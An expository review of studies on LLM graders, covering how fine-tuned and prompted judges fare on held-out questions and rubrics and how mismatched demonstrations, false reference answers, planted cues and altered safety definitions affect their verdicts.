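An older study shows how much accuracy a trained grader can lose when only the questions are new. In *I understand why I got this grade*, Aggarwal, Sil and colleagues (2024) built the EngSAF dataset from about 5,800 answers to 119 exam questions in 25 engineering courses, then fine-tuned several models to label answers correct, partially correct or incorrect. The best model, Mistral-7B, chose the right label for 75.4% of new answers to questions it had seen in training, but only 58.7% of answers to new questions. Labeling every answer "correct" would score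 a little over 40% on either set, so the model's lead over that baseline roughly halved on new questions.

Even so, the graded answers to other questions may have taught it something. Without any examples, GPT-4o graded only 48.9% of the new answers to familiar questions correctly, though the comparison is loose because the researchers didn't run it on the other set. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a grader has to learn the particular teachers' habits from their grades. This is plausible because "partially correct" covers everything between zero and full marks, so the right label often depends on how readily an instructor withheld the last mark.

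The best grader did far better in a real exam, where subject experts accepted 92.5% of its labels. But this test covered only 25 answers to each of two questions, and the experts were checking labels the grader had already given, so they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

Graders also did worse on new questions in larger and newer experiments, though the loss was smaller. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained graders to choose between a right and a wrong solution to the same mathematics problem, both written by the same language model. They trained 18 graders, one for each combination of three models, three training methods and two sets of solutions, one set by weaker, mostly older models and the other by stronger ones. They then compared each grader's accuracy on new solutions to problems used in training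 with its accuracy on new problems. Seventeen graders did worse on the new problems, by 2.1 to 10.2 percentage points, and the other did 0.6 points better.

The standard never changed in this experiment, since the correct solution was always the better one. So something the graders had learned about particular problems must have helped them. They may have remembered the final answers, and so could pick the right solution from its last line without following the argument.

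Singh and colleagues also tested graders on solutions from models whose work the graders had not been trained on. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Every grader trained on the weaker models' solutions was less accurate on the stronger models' solutions than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Graders trained on the stronger models' solutions did about as well on the weaker models' solutions as graders trained on those, with differences from −3.3 to +2.1 points. Wrong solutions by strong models may be harder to spot, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy but not the benefit of retraining, because the original and retrained graders judged the same solutions.

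### Six scores for every essay

*When Rubrics Change* (Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on held-out rubrics, using 500 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Human coders had scored every essay under six critical-thinking rubrics, two for each of the broader skills of analysing information, generating arguments and reasoning logically. All six rubrics use the same five levels, from "Not Applicable" to "Exemplifying".

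The researchers set aside a fifth of the essays for testing and held out both rubrics for one skill, so that the training data contained no rubric closely related to a test rubric. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the other essays and the other four rubrics, then gave it the text of the held-out rubrics and had it score the test essays under them. They repeated this for each skill, which gave 600 test scores, one for each of the 100 test essays under each of the six rubrics.

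Their main measure was macro F1. For each level, F1 combines precision, the share of essays the grader assigned to that level that belonged there, with recall, the share of essays belonging there that the grader assigned to it. Macro F1 is the average over the five levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. Alpha refers to Krippendorff's alpha.

| Grader, tested on held-out rubrics | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Alpha |
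|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 37.2% | 0.222 | 0.251 |
| Llama, trained without the test essays | 39.9% | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| Llama, also trained on test essays with its own scores under other rubrics | 41.2% | 0.376 | 0.368 |
| Llama, also trained on test essays with human scores under other rubrics | 47.0% | 0.431 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5-mini, no examples | 49.2% | 0.410 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 53.2% | 0.450 | 0.476 |

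Training on other rubrics raised Llama's macro F1 from 0.222 to 0.353 but raised its accuracy by less than three points. Ashok Kumar and colleagues attribute the gain to calibration, because the model put most essays in a few levels before training and used the whole scale afterward. So at least part of the gain on the new rubrics came from using more of the score scale.

The rise from 0.353 to 0.431 came instead from training the model on human scores of the test essays under the other four rubrics. In neither case had it seen a score under the held-out rubric. But an essay that draws excellent conclusions probably also handles evidence fairly well, so a model could guess the new score from the others without relying much on the new rubric. The 0.431 therefore measures how well the grader applies a new rubric to essays it has already seen scored under other rubrics, while the 0.353 measures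 how well it applies a new rubric to new essays. Training on the model's own guesses about the test essays gave a smaller gain, which wasn't statistically significant.

A different addition helped on new test essays. The researchers had GPT-4.1 describe each essay by six general traits, such as how clearly it states its claim and how well it links evidence to that claim. Training Llama to predict these traits along with the score raised macro F1 from 0.353 to 0.403. But GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than Llama, so Llama may have benefited from GPT-4.1's reading of the training essays as much as from the use of traits.

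None of these scores is high. *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study the essays come from, reports the number of essays at each level under each rubric. Based on those counts, a majority-class baseline that always chose the most common level for each rubric would have an accuracy of about 53% and a macro F1 of about 0.36 over all 500 essays. Those figures match GPT-5's accuracy and the trained Llama's macro F1 on new essays. The baseline has an unfair advantage, since the graders didn't know which level was most common under each rubric. Still, GPT-5's macro F1 of 0.450 is much better evidence than its accuracy that it was applying the rubrics.

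### Why every essay needs a score under every rubric

With a score for every essay under every rubric, researchers can change either the rubric or the essays while keeping the other the same. If the coders had instead scored half the essays for evidence and the other half for conclusions, a grader trained on the first half and tested on the second would face new essays and a new rubric together. If its agreement with the humans fell, the second half might simply have been harder to score.

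The design also gives each essay several correct scores, one for each rubric. Of the 500 essays, 287 score at the lowest level for synthesizing sources, mostly because they cite none, but no essay scores at the lowest level for drawing conclusions. A grader that judges only general quality will give an essay similar scores under both rubrics, and at least one of those scores will often be wrong.

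Peczuh and colleagues had already trained Llama 3.1 8B on some of these rubrics and tested it on others. On new essays scored with rubrics from its training, the best version of the model reached an accuracy of 60.4% and an alpha of 0.606, just above the 0.6 they required of their human coders. When they held out both rubrics for a skill, accuracy fell to 45.7% and alpha to 0.422. The model had seen most of those essays under the other rubrics, so the comparable figures in the table are 47.0% and 0.412, which are close.

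They also removed the level descriptions from the prompt, leaving only each rubric's name and a short definition. Alpha barely changed under familiar rubrics (from 0.606 to 0.599) but fell almost to zero under held-out ones. The model evidently didn't need to read a rubric it had been trained on, so high agreement under a familiar rubric is no evidence that a grader follows the rubric's text. Having the model write a short justification before its score slightly lowered accuracy under familiar rubrics but raised it by about ten points under held-out ones, perhaps because writing one made the model connect the essay to the unfamiliar descriptions.

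Without any graded examples, GPT-5 did better than the trained model on held-out rubrics, with an accuracy of 54.3% and an alpha of 0.487. Examples from other rubrics must therefore improve on a high baseline when the grader is a capable model that can already read the new rubric.

### When a new rubric is too easy a test

A grader can do well on rubrics it has never seen without using them much. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 models on about 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 accompanying tasks and 100,000 responses, all written by GPT-4. The larger grader's scores correlated with the intended scores at 0.861 on familiar rubrics and 0.860 on 50 new ones. This near-identical performance suggests but does not establish that the grader can apply new standards.

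But GPT-4 had written each response for only one rubric, to earn a particular score. A response written to earn 1 point may well look poor under almost any rubric. The prompt also contained a reference answer worth 5 points, so the grader could have judged a response by how closely it resembled that answer. Two of the researchers' experiments with their smaller grader support this explanation. Leaving out the rubric lowered its correlation on new rubrics from 0.847 to 0.745, which is still as high as GPT-4's 0.743 with the rubric. Leaving out the reference answer instead lowered it to 0.626.

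*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) further weakens the original result. They trained DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth the size of the smaller Prometheus model, on the same data, and it reached 0.813 on the new rubrics, nearly as good as the full language model. Scores on this test therefore probably depend more on familiarity with how GPT-4 wrote the responses than on understanding each rubric. On three other sets of tasks, with rubrics of their own, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4's scores was only about 0.47. Kim and colleagues suggest that these tasks were much shorter than those in the training data.

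In the same study, Huang and colleagues also changed the form of the judgement. Prometheus scores one response at a time, while JudgeLM, another fine-tuned grader, picks the better of two. On JudgeLM's own test, JudgeLM was right 82.4% of the time. Prometheus was right 24.6% of the time when it picked between the two responses directly, and 54.2% when it scored each one separately and the researchers compared the scores. So a large part of Prometheus's failure was due to the unfamiliar format, though a careless experimenter could easily have concluded that it didn't understand the standard.

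Changing the instructions hardly changed what the graders did. Auto-J, a third fine-tuned grader, was 87.4% accurate at detecting toxic messages with a prompt about toxicity and 87.7% with its usual general prompt. Huang and colleagues also used conflict items, in this case pairs of responses in which the wrong one looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. On four sets of these pairs, the fine-tuned graders chose the right response only 17% to 47% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the fine-tuned graders were favoring the response that looked better.

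These graders are a poor guide to prompted ones for another reason. Adding two to four demonstrations to JudgeLM's prompt lowered its accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. Narrow training had apparently left it unable to use examples in a prompt, which is the very ability that a few-shot grader depends on. (General models didn't reliably benefit either. On another grader's test set, demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about six points and lowered GPT-4's by eleven.)

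### The same test for a prompted grader

To test a prompted grader on a held-out standard, researchers need answers that humans have scored under two rubrics, A and B. The test answers are always scored under B, and every prompt includes B's text. The prompts differ only in the demonstrations:

1. No demonstrations.
2. Demonstrations with their scores under A, along with A's text and a note that these scores follow A.
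3. The same demonstrations with their scores under B.

Without the note in the second prompt, the examples would contradict the rubric, and a grader that followed the examples would have misread an ambiguous prompt rather than failed to understand B.

The ordinary few-shot gain is how much agreement with the human scores rises from the first prompt to the third, and the transfer is how much it rises from the first to the second. Suppose the grader matches the human scores on 60% of answers without demonstrations, 66% with A's scores and 75% with B's. The few-shot gain is then 15 points, and 6 of those points carried over from the wrong rubric.

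Positive transfer usually means that the examples supplied something both rubrics need, such as the reply format, the score scale or a sense of how strictly to mark. That may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the grader learned a standard from the examples. If the second prompt does as well as the third, the scores under B helped no more than the scores under A.

Zero transfer means that demonstrations scored under A had no net effect on grading under B. If the same demonstrations improve grading under B when they carry B's scores, the gain must depend on those scores. We would expect this from a grader that had learned B from the examples, but also from one that copied scores from similar answers, so the near-duplicate controls are still necessary.

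Negative transfer means the examples made the grader depart from the rubric it was supposed to apply. It may have copied the scores that similar answers received under A, or learned A's rule and kept using it after the prompt called for B.

Copying can also produce positive transfer, however. Suppose the grader gives an answer its score under A with probability c, and otherwise grades as it would without demonstrations. Let z be its accuracy without demonstrations and q the share of test answers that have the same score under both rubrics. If z is the same for answers on which the rubrics agree and those on which they differ, then

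accuracy with A's examples = (1 − c)z + cq

transfer = c(q − z)

The transfer is positive whenever the two rubrics agree more often than the grader was right to begin with. With z at 60% and c at one half:

| Answers with the same score under A and B | Accuracy with A's examples | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | +10 points |

The grader behaves identically in all three rows, so the overall transfer depends as much on the choice of rubrics as on the grader. The solution is to look separately at the answers on which the rubrics differ, where this grader's accuracy falls from 60% to 30% in every row. A grader that had learned only the reply format or the scale should not get worse on these answers. Counting how often this grader's wrong scores equal the score under A makes the check more direct.

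The most useful puddle answers for this test are those that score very differently under the teacher's two rubrics. An answer that gives all four scientific ideas but no observations earns 4 points under the ideas rubric and 0 under the evidence rubric. An answer that describes two observations and explains nothing earns 0 and 2. If the grader's prompt contains six demonstrations scored for ideas and the evidence rubric, it should give the first answer 0. A score near 4 would mean that it was still grading for ideas, because of either the demonstrations or its own prior. Comparing that score with the score it gives without demonstrations separates the two causes. A rubric that reverses the usual standard tests the prior more severely.

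The critical-thinking essays suit this experiment well because they already have scores under six rubrics, and the published counts of essays at each level help in choosing a pair of rubrics. Most essays have one of the two lowest levels under the rubric for synthesizing sources and the middle level under the rubric for evaluating evidence. From these counts, at most 31% of essays can have the same level under both. That is below GPT-5's accuracy without examples, which was about 54% across the six rubrics, so a grader that copied levels from one of these rubrics to the other would probably show negative transfer. For the rubrics on facts and logical fallacies, as many as 86% of essays could have the same level under both, so a grader that copied might appear to have learned the standard.

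When the rubrics differ this much, demonstrations scored under A also show the wrong mix of levels for B. That mix alone can shift a grader's verdicts, as it did for the Llama grader with the yes-heavy prompt. One remedy is to choose demonstrations whose scores under A are a rearrangement of their scores under B. For example, three answers might score 0, 2 and 4 under A and 4, 0 and 2 under B. The second and third prompts then contain the same answers and the same scores, and differ only in which answer gets which score.

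Peczuh and colleagues provide two of the three conditions. They gave GPT-5 essays graded on the same rubric it was applying, and its alpha rose from 0.487 to 0.542. Macro F1 also rose, from 0.443 to 0.457, but accuracy fell slightly, from 54.3% to 53.2%. Using one, three or five examples made little difference. The researchers think the examples helped GPT-5 recognize the rarer levels, which could be a matter of how it used the scale. Running the same prompts with examples from a different rubric would show how much of the modest gain depended on the standard.

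Lail and Markham found that an example from another category of task helped GPT-5.4 as much as one from the same category. This comes close to showing positive transfer, but the two categories may share a standard, because a grader can look for the most correct and helpful response in both.

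## What happens when the examples are deliberately mismatched?

A held-out rubric changes the whole standard at once. The teacher can run a narrower test by making her demonstrations wrong in one respect, for example by swapping the scores among the six puddle answers. The reply format, prompt length and mix of scores stay the same, so any part of the few-shot gain that remains didn't depend on which answer had which score.

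### Breaking one link at a time

Researchers have broken several different links between the examples and the standard. This is how each break would look in the teacher's prompt:

| Link broken | Change to the prompt | Where a surviving gain could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The six answers swap scores | Reply format, score scale, recognizing the task |
| Rater | A colleague's scores replace hers | Format, scale, or a standard both teachers share |
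| Topic | Six graded answers about rust replace the puddle answers | Format, scale, her general strictness |
| Reference answer | The model answer has the water soaking into the ground | The grader's own knowledge of science |
| Surface cue | The stock phrase moves to the low-scoring answers | Anything except the phrase |

Yoo and colleagues proposed a ratio for random labels that measures the share of the gain from examples that is lost, and it works for any of these mismatches. Suppose the grader scores 60% of answers correctly without examples, 78% with six answers scored by the teacher, and 72% with the same six scored by her colleague. Then 6 of the 18 points, or a third of the gain, depended on whose scores they were. A ratio above 1 means the grader did worse with mismatched examples than with none. The ratio is unreliable when the matched examples barely help, because it divides by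 the gain.

Shuffling the scores often leaves most of them correct. With three high scores and three low ones, half of the 20 possible arrangements give at least four of the six answers the right score. The teacher can instead average over many shuffles or reverse every score. But reversing them changes the proportion of high scores unless high and low scores are equally common, and that proportion also affects the grader. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the prompt with three yeses and one no led the grader, out of 200 answers, to accept 66 that humans had rejected and to reject only 7 that humans had accepted.

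The choice of examples matters even without any mismatch. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, the acceptance rate on one dataset ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. The example also went to the model that wrote the answers, so the grader didn't cause all of this variation. If a mismatched set does worse than one matched set, the reason may be an unlucky draw rather than the mismatch.

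### Another person's examples

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to make graders imitate individual people. Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing one reply or "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both tasks, and each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgments. Forty of each annotator's judgments per task served as demonstrations and the other sixty as the test.

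The researchers tried four models with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. Some prompts also included the person's spoken explanation of each choice, a log of their clicks and mouse movements, or both. On harmlessness, accuracy rose from 45.2% without demonstrations to an average of 48.0% across all 64 combinations. On helpfulness, it rose from 49.6% to 51.0%. Explanations helped most, while the logs often made the graders less accurate.

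The largest gain was 9.9 points, from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their explanations. The same set-up gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. Because the 9.9-point gain was the largest of 64 results, a new test would probably find a smaller one. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only three of the 64 gains on harmlessness remained significant, and none on helpfulness did.

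To check whether the gains depended on the person, He and colleagues took the verdicts a model had given while imitating other annotators of the same pair and scored them against the target person's verdict. They kept the model and the type and number of demonstrations the same. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness, own | Harmlessness, others' | Helpfulness, own | Helpfulness, others' |
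|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3 | 44.5 | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| 8 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 48.3 |

Overall, a person's own examples gave 47.7% against 45.0% on harmlessness (p = 0.019), and 51.5% against 47.1% on helpfulness (p < 0.001). They helped for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and 20 on helpfulness. The advantage grew with more examples only on harmlessness, where it was negligible with one example. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one example and hardly changed after that. He and colleagues report the growth as a general pattern, which they take as a sign of genuine personalization.

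Examples from other annotators barely improved on the zero-shot prompt for harmlessness and did about 2.5 points worse for helpfulness, so nearly all of the average gain depended on whose examples the prompt contained. The swap covers only the 84% of cases in which another annotator's verdict was available, but average results with the annotator's own examples differ by at most half a point between these cases and the full set.

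A better sense of how often each verdict occurs probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers balanced the verdicts in the prompts wherever they could, and the control reuses the same model outputs. But the annotators had mostly judged different pairs, so the swap changed the example pairs as well as the person. Two helpfulness annotators also used "neutral" so rarely that the graders imitating them weren't given that option, which revealed something about those annotators that wasn't in the examples. The teacher could change only the person by having a colleague regrade the same six answers.

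The graders had learned something about each person, but not much. Always giving a person's most common verdict would have been 1.9 points more accurate than the graders on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically reliable. This baseline has an advantage, because the balanced prompts didn't show how often each person chose "neutral".

He and colleagues also looked at pairs on which a person had disagreed with the majority of the three annotators. The graders matched that person 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. Guessing at random among three possible verdicts would be right 33.3% of the time, so the swap is much better evidence of personalization. The researchers instead emphasize that predicting the majority verdict would never be right on these pairs.

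Some studies use examples scored by a different rater from the one the grader is judged against, though not to test the effect of the mismatch. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) used two worked examples per exam question, with scores and explanations from another model, but took human marks as the ground truth. If such examples improved agreement with the human marks, that would show at most that the other model's standard overlaps with the human one.

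### Examples from another kind of task

Lail and Markham changed the topic of the examples instead. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each of about 1,750 questions from 1 to 10, and got a question right only if it scored the best response higher than the other three. The questions fell into five categories, including mathematics and safety. Some prompts included one response that the model had already scored for a different question.

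| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score per response | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| Bad response, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |

Lail and Markham conclude from the two identical figures of 72.4% that the example anchors the scoring scale in general and teaches nothing specific to the category. They may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because there was almost no gain for a mismatched example to remove. A good response in the same category added 0.7 points, within a margin of error of about 2.1, and that gain disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores.

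Accuracy rose more on the mathematics questions alone, from 61.2% without an example to 67.8% with a mathematics example and 68.0% with one from another category, although the margins of error there are about 7 points. An example could have raised accuracy without teaching the grader any mathematics, just by spreading out the scores, because ties counted as errors and about a fifth of the questions ended in a tie without an example.

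The grader did improve when given information about the standard. Adding one sentence on what matters in each category raised its accuracy to 74.7% with one score per response and to 83.6% with eight.

### A wrong reference answer

Giving a grader a false reference answer tests whether it follows the material in its prompt when that material is wrong. This is related to giving it a mismatched demonstration but is not the same, because a reference answer contains no pupil's work and no score.

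Yeadon and colleagues ran this test on 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks, each answered once by GPT-3.5. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt the correct solutions in simple ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or making it ten times too large or small. The same five models that marked the Durham essays then graded GPT-3.5's answers. The table shows results for their average mark, with the error as a share of the marks available.

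| Solution in the prompt | Error | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.772 |

Giving the models a false solution made their error about two and a half times as large as giving them no solution, but left most of the ranking unchanged. The models did worst on answers that deserved full marks, where individual models' errors rose from about 0.04–0.12 without a false solution to 0.29–0.60 with one.

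Averaging also hides some of the damage to the ranking. The correlations for individual models fell by 0.10 to 0.20, while the correlation for the models' average fell by 0.08. Each question had only one answer, so the ranking compares answers to different questions. If the correlations use raw marks, the mismatch will lower them less, because answers to questions worth more marks tend to earn more regardless of quality.

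Yeadon and colleagues take the errors as proof that the models defer to the reference. But the prompt told the models to mark answers against the supplied solution and to be strict about what earned credit, so a model that took off marks was partly following instructions.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that some graders seemed to disregard the reference answers they were given. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones, then wrote one candidate answer to match the original reference and another to match the false one. The grader had to say whether a candidate matched the reference it had been given. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. With the same false references, Qwen3-30B scored 49.3%, and a version trained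 to reason before answering scored 85.2%.

The graders mostly failed by rejecting answers that did match the false reference. This problem almost vanished when the replacement agreed with what the grader already believed, which shows that the graders could do the comparison. Adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt barely changed the gap between true and false references on the science questions, which went from 48.7 to 49.2 points, while a more forceful instruction reduced it to 34.1. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2 points, so reasoning first doesn't reliably help.

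Much of both results could come from a grader giving credit only to answers that match the reference and also look true. Given a false solution, such a grader would mark down correct physics answers because they don't match it. In Lee and colleagues' test, it would reject the true answers because they don't match the reference and the matching answers because they look false. It would then be right half the time, close to GPT-4o's 49.8%. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.3 70B scored only 36.2% and must have accepted some true answers that didn't match the reference.

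Models also respond differently to different kinds of misleading material. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) contrasts Lee and colleagues' result with work by Kapetanovic and colleagues, whose graders shifted their scores toward earlier ones in the prompt even when told to disregard them. A demonstration's score may therefore influence a grader that would resist a false reference answer.

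### Planted surface cues

Researchers can also leave the scores intact and add a meaningless feature that predicts them. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* with GPT-2 and OPT, two model families now mainly of historical interest. In a prompt with four labelled reviews, they added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every review with one of the two labels. They then added it to test reviews that deserved the other label. A model that relied on the added sentence instead of the reviews' meaning would get these wrong.

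OPT-13B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 96.0% to 62.3% when the sentence was in both the examples and the test reviews. Adding it only to the examples, or only to the test reviews, changed the OPT models' accuracy by less than five points. The drop therefore came from the link between the sentence and the label, not just from odd text confusing the models. Less artificial cues, including Shakespearean style, also lowered accuracy. In a prompt with eight examples, a cue in one example lowered accuracy more than a cue in four.

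Tang and colleagues report that larger models rely more on such cues, though this depends on the cue. When the cue was a single common word, the average drop across four datasets was 9 points for the smallest OPT model and 19 for the largest. When it was the full sentence, the drops were 30 and 33, and on product reviews the largest OPT model lost the least.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024) survey this research in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* and distinguish shortcuts that models learn in training from those they pick up from the demonstrations. The second kind includes relying on particular words, writing style, the position of a piece of text, or overlap between two texts, such as a question and a passage. A grader might similarly reward an answer for sharing words with the reference answer. Song, Li and colleagues suggest that model size matters because larger models make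 better use of demonstrations, including any misleading patterns in them. This is compatible with the partial-exposure experiments, in which larger models shifted more toward whichever feature consistently accounted for the labels, as a planted cue does.

In *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried to remove misleading patterns from the examples. They used pairs of film reviews in which a few edited words reversed the sentiment, such as "I like this movie" and "I hate this movie". Everything the two reviews share appears with both labels, so it can't predict either. GPT-3.5 then judged reviews from the same collection and from two others. The table shows its accuracy with twelve examples.

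| Choice of examples | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.6% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Most similar to the test review | 96.3% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Random edited pairs | 95.4% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

Using the most similar examples helped slightly on film reviews but made results considerably worse elsewhere. The edited pairs made almost no difference on film reviews but helped on the other two collections. A test on answers from the same pool as the examples would therefore have made the wrong method look better. When Fan and colleagues asked the model to write down the rule behind four examples, it sometimes wrote one that was too narrow, such as a rule for judging reviews of comedy.

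### Conflict items for the puddle

Edited pairs are equally useful as test items. The teacher already has two conflict items, a short answer with all four ideas and a long wrong answer that contains the stock phrase. If the grader gets both wrong, she can't tell whether it was relying on length or the phrase. She can separate these two explanations by writing short answers that vary only in which ideas they include and whether they contain the phrase. The scores in the last two columns are made up.

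| Answer | Teacher | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Due to the process of evaporation, the sun's heat sent the fastest water particles into the air as gas." | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| "The sun's heat sent the fastest water particles into the air as gas." | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Due to the process of evaporation, the water soaked into the ground." | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "The water soaked into the ground." | 0 | 1 | 0 |

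Adding the demonstrations raises the grader's average error from one point to two on the two middle rows, which are the conflict items. If the pupils' real answers all resembled the top and bottom rows, the demonstrations would appear to have made the grader perfect.

The teacher measures the effect of the phrase by subtracting the score without it from the score with it, for both the right and the wrong answer, and averaging the two differences. The effect is 0 points zero-shot and ((4 − 2) + (2 − 0)) ÷ 2 = 2 points few-shot. The effect of the ideas, calculated the same way, is 2 points in both conditions. So the demonstrations taught this grader to reward the phrase and left its use of the ideas unchanged. Rescaling can't explain the improvement in the top and bottom rows, because it would give the same new score to two answers that both got 3 before.

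Testing a long version of each answer would measure the effect of length in the same way. The added sentences should be irrelevant to the standard. They could describe the playground, for example. The teacher should score all the answers before she sees the grader's results.

People fail tests like this too. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006) describes experiments in which Allen and Brooks (1991) gave people a simple, explicit rule for classifying new items. The items' resemblance to earlier training examples still influenced how people classified them. Someone can therefore know a rule and still make mistakes on look-alikes, so a few errors on conflict items don't prove that a grader lacks the standard. Having human markers grade the same items would show how many errors to expect.

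### Ignoring wrong examples and obeying them

The results of these tests limit the possible explanations, though most leave more than one:

| Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|
| The gain survives shuffled scores | It came from the format, the scale or recognizing the task |
| The gain disappears with shuffled scores | The pairing of answers and scores mattered, through copying or through a rule |
| Reversed scores push agreement below the zero-shot level | The examples overrode the prior, through copying or through a rule |
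| A colleague's scores help just as much | The grader used nothing particular to this teacher |
| Examples on another topic help just as much | The gain came from the format, the scale or general strictness |
| Scores on conflict items follow the phrase | The grader matched templates, at least on that phrase |

A grader that marks well despite wrong examples may have learned the standard well enough that a few errors don't mislead it, or it may be ignoring its examples and marking by its prior. Either kind is useful to a teacher who worries about clerical mistakes in her examples, but a grader that ignores its examples will also ignore correct examples of an unusual rule, such as the teacher's stricter one about the sun's heat. Lee and colleagues' graders were reliable as long as the reference agreed with their priors, so a test that used only true references would have missed the problem.

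A grader that follows the mismatched examples is just as hard to interpret. If the teacher reverses her six scores and the grader starts giving low marks to good answers, it has clearly used the pairing of answers and scores. It may have learned that answers with more of the ideas now score lower, or that long answers with the stock phrase do. Or it may have copied the score of the most similar example, as older models did even when the label was wrong. All three produce the same low marks on ordinary answers.

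Combining the reversal with conflict items separates the explanations. The prompt should say that the scores follow an unfamiliar standard, so that following them doesn't mean disobeying the instructions. Here is what three idealized graders would do with the short correct answer and the long wrong one:

| Grader | Original scores, short correct answer | Original scores, long wrong answer | Reversed scores, short correct answer | Reversed scores, long wrong answer |
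|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only its prior | High | Low | High | Low |
| Infers a rule about the ideas | High | Low | Low | High |
| Matches length and phrase | Low | High | High | Low |

The grader that uses only its prior looks the same as the one that infers a rule when the examples have their original scores, and the same as the template matcher when the scores are reversed. In the reversed case, the template matcher's two reversals cancel out, so it gives the marks that a sensible science teacher would. The teacher therefore needs both sets of results to tell the three graders apart.

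## Could the grader have reached the same verdicts without the examples?

A grader that uses only its prior beliefs about good work reproduces the teacher's original scores as well as one that has worked out her rule. An evaluator can test for this by changing the standard. Even a grader that does learn from the six answers may learn only what a single written sentence could have told it, which the evaluator can test by replacing the examples with a written rule. The evaluator has to consider both possibilities before crediting the examples for correct verdicts.

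### Graders that hardly need the definition

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* measured how much safety graders rely on the definition of "unsafe" in their prompts. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three built for safety checks, judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe. Most of the requests were in French, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. The definition covered five categories, such as self-harm and sexual content. In most categories, a request was unsafe only if it went beyond asking for neutral information.

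Deleting the definition changed average accuracy by at most about two points. The models had evidently learned a similar definition in training, which is plausible because AI companies' safety policies overlap heavily.

The researchers then altered the definition in two ways. One version made everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. The other made any mention of the five categories unsafe, even a request for help resources. On average, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts, though the new definitions required changing more than 15%. Part of this shortfall may not be a failure to follow the definitions, because a grader that was already too strict had less to change under the stricter one. But balanced accuracy also fell, from 67% to 58% under the first altered definition and to 54% under the second. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on safe and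 on unsafe requests, so always giving the same verdict would score 50%.

A wrong verdict can come from misreading the request or from misapplying the definition, and the study separates the two with a formula:

verdict = g(h(x), s)

Here h works out the category and severity of request x, and g applies definition s to the result. To test h, the researchers kept the definition fixed and explained unfamiliar terms in the requests, such as "learn Chinese", a taunt telling an underperforming sports player to expect a transfer to China. On 194 English requests with recent slang or events, the explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations made little difference. The altered definitions test g, because the request stays the same. The graders that responded to explanations were not reliably the same ones that responded to new definitions.

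Demonstrations can also help at either step. If a pupil writes that "the sky drank the puddle" and the teacher gives a point for it, that demonstration may help a grader understand the next pupil who uses the phrase, even if the grader already knew the teacher's rule.

To find out why the graders changed so few verdicts under the new definitions, the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked for class 1 or class 2 instead. The graders then changed more than twice as many verdicts. Under the first altered definition, balanced accuracy rose from 58% to 68%, as high as under the original. Under the stricter definition, accuracy on requests rose only from 54% to 56%, and when the graders judged chatbots' replies as well, it fell from 68% to 49%. So neutral names led to more changes, but not always to more accurate verdicts. The new prompts also described the classes differently, which may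 account for some of the effect.

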